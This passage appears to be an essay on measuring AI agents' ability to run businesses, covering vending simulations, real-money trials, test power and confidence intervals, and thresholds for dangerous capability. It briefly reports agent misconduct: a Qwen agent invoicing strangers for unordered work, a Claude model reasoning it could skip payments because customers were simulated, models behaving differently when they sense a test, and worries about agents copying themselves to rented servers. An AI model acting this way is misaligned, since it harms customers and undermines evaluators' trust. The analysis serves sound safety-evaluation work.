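| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 |

The table should also have a row for an agent that does nothing. Simulated time passes only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that never used one would apparently keep its $500, which is higher than the average result for four of the nine models. An agent that only skipped to the next day each time would run out of money after 250 days.

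Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to doing nothing in its worst run, in which it sold nothing and still finished with $476. It tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, decided the business had failed, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

The runs varied a lot around these averages. Claude made money in three runs out of five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash in only one, which must have ended at around $900 to produce the average in the table. A developer who tested that model once would most likely have concluded that it couldn't run a business.

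The human baseline is one person who had never seen the task and worked on it for five hours. Their run covered 67 simulated days and gained about $5 a day. Judging from the published averages, o3-mini gained about $4 a day over roughly 107 days, so it probably beat the person only because its runs lasted longer. Claude gained about $14 a day, which is a real lead over this person but doesn't show how it would compare with experienced shopkeepers.

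### Longer tests and a better baseline

In the second version, every agent has a full simulated year and the score is its bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds. An agent that does nothing now goes bankrupt, so this baseline is much easier to beat than in the first version.

On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094. If the margins are standard errors, the lead is 1.8 standard errors and could be luck. If they are standard deviations between runs, the lead is 4.1 standard errors and almost certainly real.

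These scores have no measured human baseline. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. The estimate is useful as a ceiling, but a real person dealing with dishonest suppliers might make much less.

A simple stocking rule is a more informative baseline than doing nothing. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models a network of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, using demand patterns from real sales records. Their baseline was a program that ordered stock with textbook formulas and adjusted prices by trial and error.

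| | Final net assets, in thousands of yuan | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Stocking rule | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

Every run ended above the starting 40,000 yuan, while an idle agent would have paid 14,400 yuan in machine rent and finished with 25,600. All five models look like competent managers when compared with an idle agent, but only one does when compared with the stocking rule.

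GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the rule is about five standard errors, just above the 4.3 needed for significance with three runs. But all the runs used the same simulated world and random seed, so they are more like one market period than three. The lead could shrink or grow in a world with different customers.

### Trials with real money

Agents have done much worse running real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave three current models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and let them trade for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models.

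GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203, mostly because it advertised more. An agent that left its money in the bank would have beaten all of them, and Andon Labs remarked that Astra won by concluding that doing nothing paid best. This ranking is close to useless as a measure of which agent could earn a living. An evaluator worried about that ability should probably care more about Claude's sales than Astra's first place.

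The simulation results would have suggested a different conclusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Claude Fable made only about a third as much money in the simulation as GPT-6 Astra.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher trial, in which seven agents were given $300 each and told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers, and together they spent about $360 of their capital and $2,800 on inference, the computing needed to run the models. A Qwen model sent strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered, some for $599. The organisers cancelled the invoices, but a single $599 payment would have covered the average agent's costs, so one such payment can decide the result of a three-day test.

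Early reports from shops can mislead in the same way. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is based on a Stockholm café's first two weeks, when curiosity may bring in customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another Andon Labs shop as losing money fast. Anthropic reports that its first AI shopkeeper lost money over time, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes below cost.

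### What a weak test can tell us

Suppose that 10% of systems like the one being tested have a dangerous capability, and that the test has a power of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 have the capability and 30 of those test positive. Of the other 900, 45 (5%) test positive by luck. A positive result therefore raises the probability that a system has the capability from 10% to 30/75 = 40%. Of the 925 systems that test negative, 70 have the capability, so a negative result lowers the probability only to 70/925 ≈ 7.6%.

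| Probability before the test | Power | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 30% | 86% | 42% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 17% |

A negative result from a test with 30% power barely changes what we should believe, and many tests in noisy domains have even less power. For example, a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 17% chance of showing a significant lead after one year.

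Repeating a weak test can help. Five independent negative results at 30% power would lower the probability that the agent has the ability from 10% to about 2.4%, nearly the same as one negative result at 80% power. But the repeats have to be independent, because five runs with the same faulty software would tend to miss the same ability. The chance of at least one false alarm would also rise from 5% to 23%.

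### Ruling a capability in or out

To judge whether a system is safe, a developer needs more than a p-value. A better method is to first set a level of concern, the lowest performance that would call for stronger safeguards, and then compare the whole confidence interval with it. The developer can rule the capability in only if the entire interval lies above that level, and rule it out only if the entire interval lies below. If the level falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

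Suppose the concern is that an agent could break even in business, not counting the cost of its own computing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for each of the 15 businesses, which is enough to calculate rough intervals for the three models.

| Model | Average result per business | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | −$208 to +$29 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | −$415 to +$10 |
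| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | −$347 to −$165 |

Every business lost money, but only Gemini's interval lies entirely below zero. The test can't quite rule out that Astra and Claude would break even on average over many more similar businesses.

Even Gemini's interval may be too narrow, because a few start-ups earn most of the profits and a sample of five will usually include none of them. Counting successes avoids assumptions about how profits vary. If 45% of a model's businesses were profitable, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of no success in five. So five failures rule out only success rates above 45%.

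Ruling out a success rate of 5% or more would require 59 failures in a row. At the average loss in this trial, those runs would cost about $10,800 plus inference, which is cheap for a large developer. But they would show only what happens within 77 hours, and a business often needs longer than that to find customers.

### Who has to prove what

This rule reverses the usual burden of proof. In a tournament, we assume that an agent has no skill until its results show otherwise, which makes sense when a developer wants to promote or sell it. In a safety decision, the same assumption would let a developer clear a model by running a small test and finding nothing. Under the rule-out standard, a small test produces a wide interval, which gives the developer a reason to run a bigger one.

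The objection is that the rule would trigger safeguards on little evidence. A new model has no results, so its interval includes every level of concern. Taken literally, the rule would treat a weak model as dangerous until someone had paid for years of trading data. Safeguards delay releases and block legitimate users, and developers that could afford large tests would gain an advantage over those that couldn't.

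Wanting to be safe could justify any safeguard, so the decision also has to account for costs. If safeguards would prevent the harm completely, they are worth having when the probability of the capability times the cost of the harm exceeds the cost of the safeguards. If that probability is 7.6%, the harm has to be more than about 13 times as costly as the safeguards, and if it is 2.3%, about 44 times. Even the second condition is easy to meet for a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, but it may not be for an agent that might earn a few hundred dollars a month.

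An inconclusive result could lead to smaller steps first, such as monitoring the model's use or running a larger test. Other evidence can also reduce the uncertainty. For example, if a stronger model has failed a large test of the same ability, a weaker one needs less testing.

### Is beating the best the right threshold?

An agent can be dangerous without beating the market or the best humans. It can keep itself running if it earns more than it costs. In the Vending-Bench simulation, GPT-6 Sol made a profit of about $13,900 in a year and cost $104 to run. GPT-6 Astra made about $15,000 and cost $810. Someone could run nearly eight copies of Sol for the cost of running one copy of Astra, and earn around seven times as much, if there were enough machines for them all.

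AutoVend is a clearer example of this. Running GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much as running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but produced only 2.9 times as much growth. DeepSeek did worse than the stocking rule and would fail any test that required beating a good baseline, but it may be the more worrying model if the danger is thousands of cheap agents that each earn a little.

Running more copies of an agent raises profits only up to a point, because the copies compete for the same customers. When Andon Labs put GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 at one location, their combined balance was 22% lower than the total when each ran alone. In trading, a thousand copies of an agent that loses money after costs will lose a thousand times as much, so beating the market is still the right threshold for an agent meant to fund itself from trading profits.

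In forecasting, whether the best bots have matched professionals matters less for safety than for the tournament. A system only as good as a keen amateur could forecast how thousands of officials or customers would react, at perhaps a dollar or so per question, and no team of professionals could work that fast. The threshold for concern should therefore depend on the feared harm and what it would take to cause it, rather than on human performance, which is a convenient benchmark but can be too high or too low.

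### Agents tested below their best

A confidence interval accounts for luck in the test, but not for the possibility that the agent could have done better with different scaffolding, which can be the larger source of error. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and combines its answers. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

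The estimate comes from Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament. The five best bots with scaffolding beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while plain bots improve by about 0.9 points a month as new models come out. Dividing the lead by the monthly improvement gives roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress. This is probably somewhat too high, because Metaculus took the top five finishers and some of their lead will have been luck. The estimate also covers only forecasting, and scaffolding may help more or less in other work.

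Even so, nine months of progress is a lot for a developer to leave out. On Vending-Bench 2, the best score has risen by about $822 a month. If scaffolding were worth nine months there too, a plain agent's result would understate its potential by around $7,400, several times the margins on the leaderboard. A judgment that rules out a dangerous capability needs an allowance for better scaffolding on top of the statistical interval, particularly since users can keep improving the scaffolding after a model's release.

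Some agents hold back for other reasons. In the trial of 15 businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. The rules also banned cold outreach, a ban that an agent outside anyone's control could ignore. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Better behaviour doesn't always lower earnings, since Andon Labs never saw the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, lie. But a low score may reflect a model's willingness as well as its ability.

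Models may also act differently because they recognize that the test isn't real. In an Andon Labs talk reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because customers are "part of the simulation anyway". An agent might score higher by cheating simulated suppliers when it would treat real ones honestly, or score lower by putting in less effort.

### Testing the feared task itself

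A direct test usually gives more information for the money than a noisy contest. If evaluators fear that an agent could rent a server, copy itself to it and keep paying the bill, they can set up those steps in a controlled environment and check each one. Luck has little effect on whether a server is running, and they can repeat the task as often as they like. A trading contest would take years to give a clear result, and evaluators would then have to guess how trading skill relates to those steps.

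Direct tests need clear scoring too. The main results of *RepliBench* count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts will pass about half the time. This scoring is sensible for an agent that can keep trying without anyone noticing, but much too generous for one that would be caught after its first mistake.

Safety and law limit how far such tests can go. Bottleneck Labs stopped its Qwen agent after the complaints came in, so nobody knows whether the unsolicited invoices would have brought in money. Passing each step separately also doesn't show that an agent can do them all in a row. If it completes each of ten steps 90% of the time and can't recover from failures, it will complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

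Long business simulations help with that last problem because they show whether an agent stays on course for months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop as a good preliminary test of managing and acquiring economic resources, and "preliminary" seems right. A strong result, with an interval above the level of concern and a lead over a simple rule, is a good reason to run a direct test soon. A poor result doesn't justify skipping that test if the contest was short, noisy or badly scaffolded.
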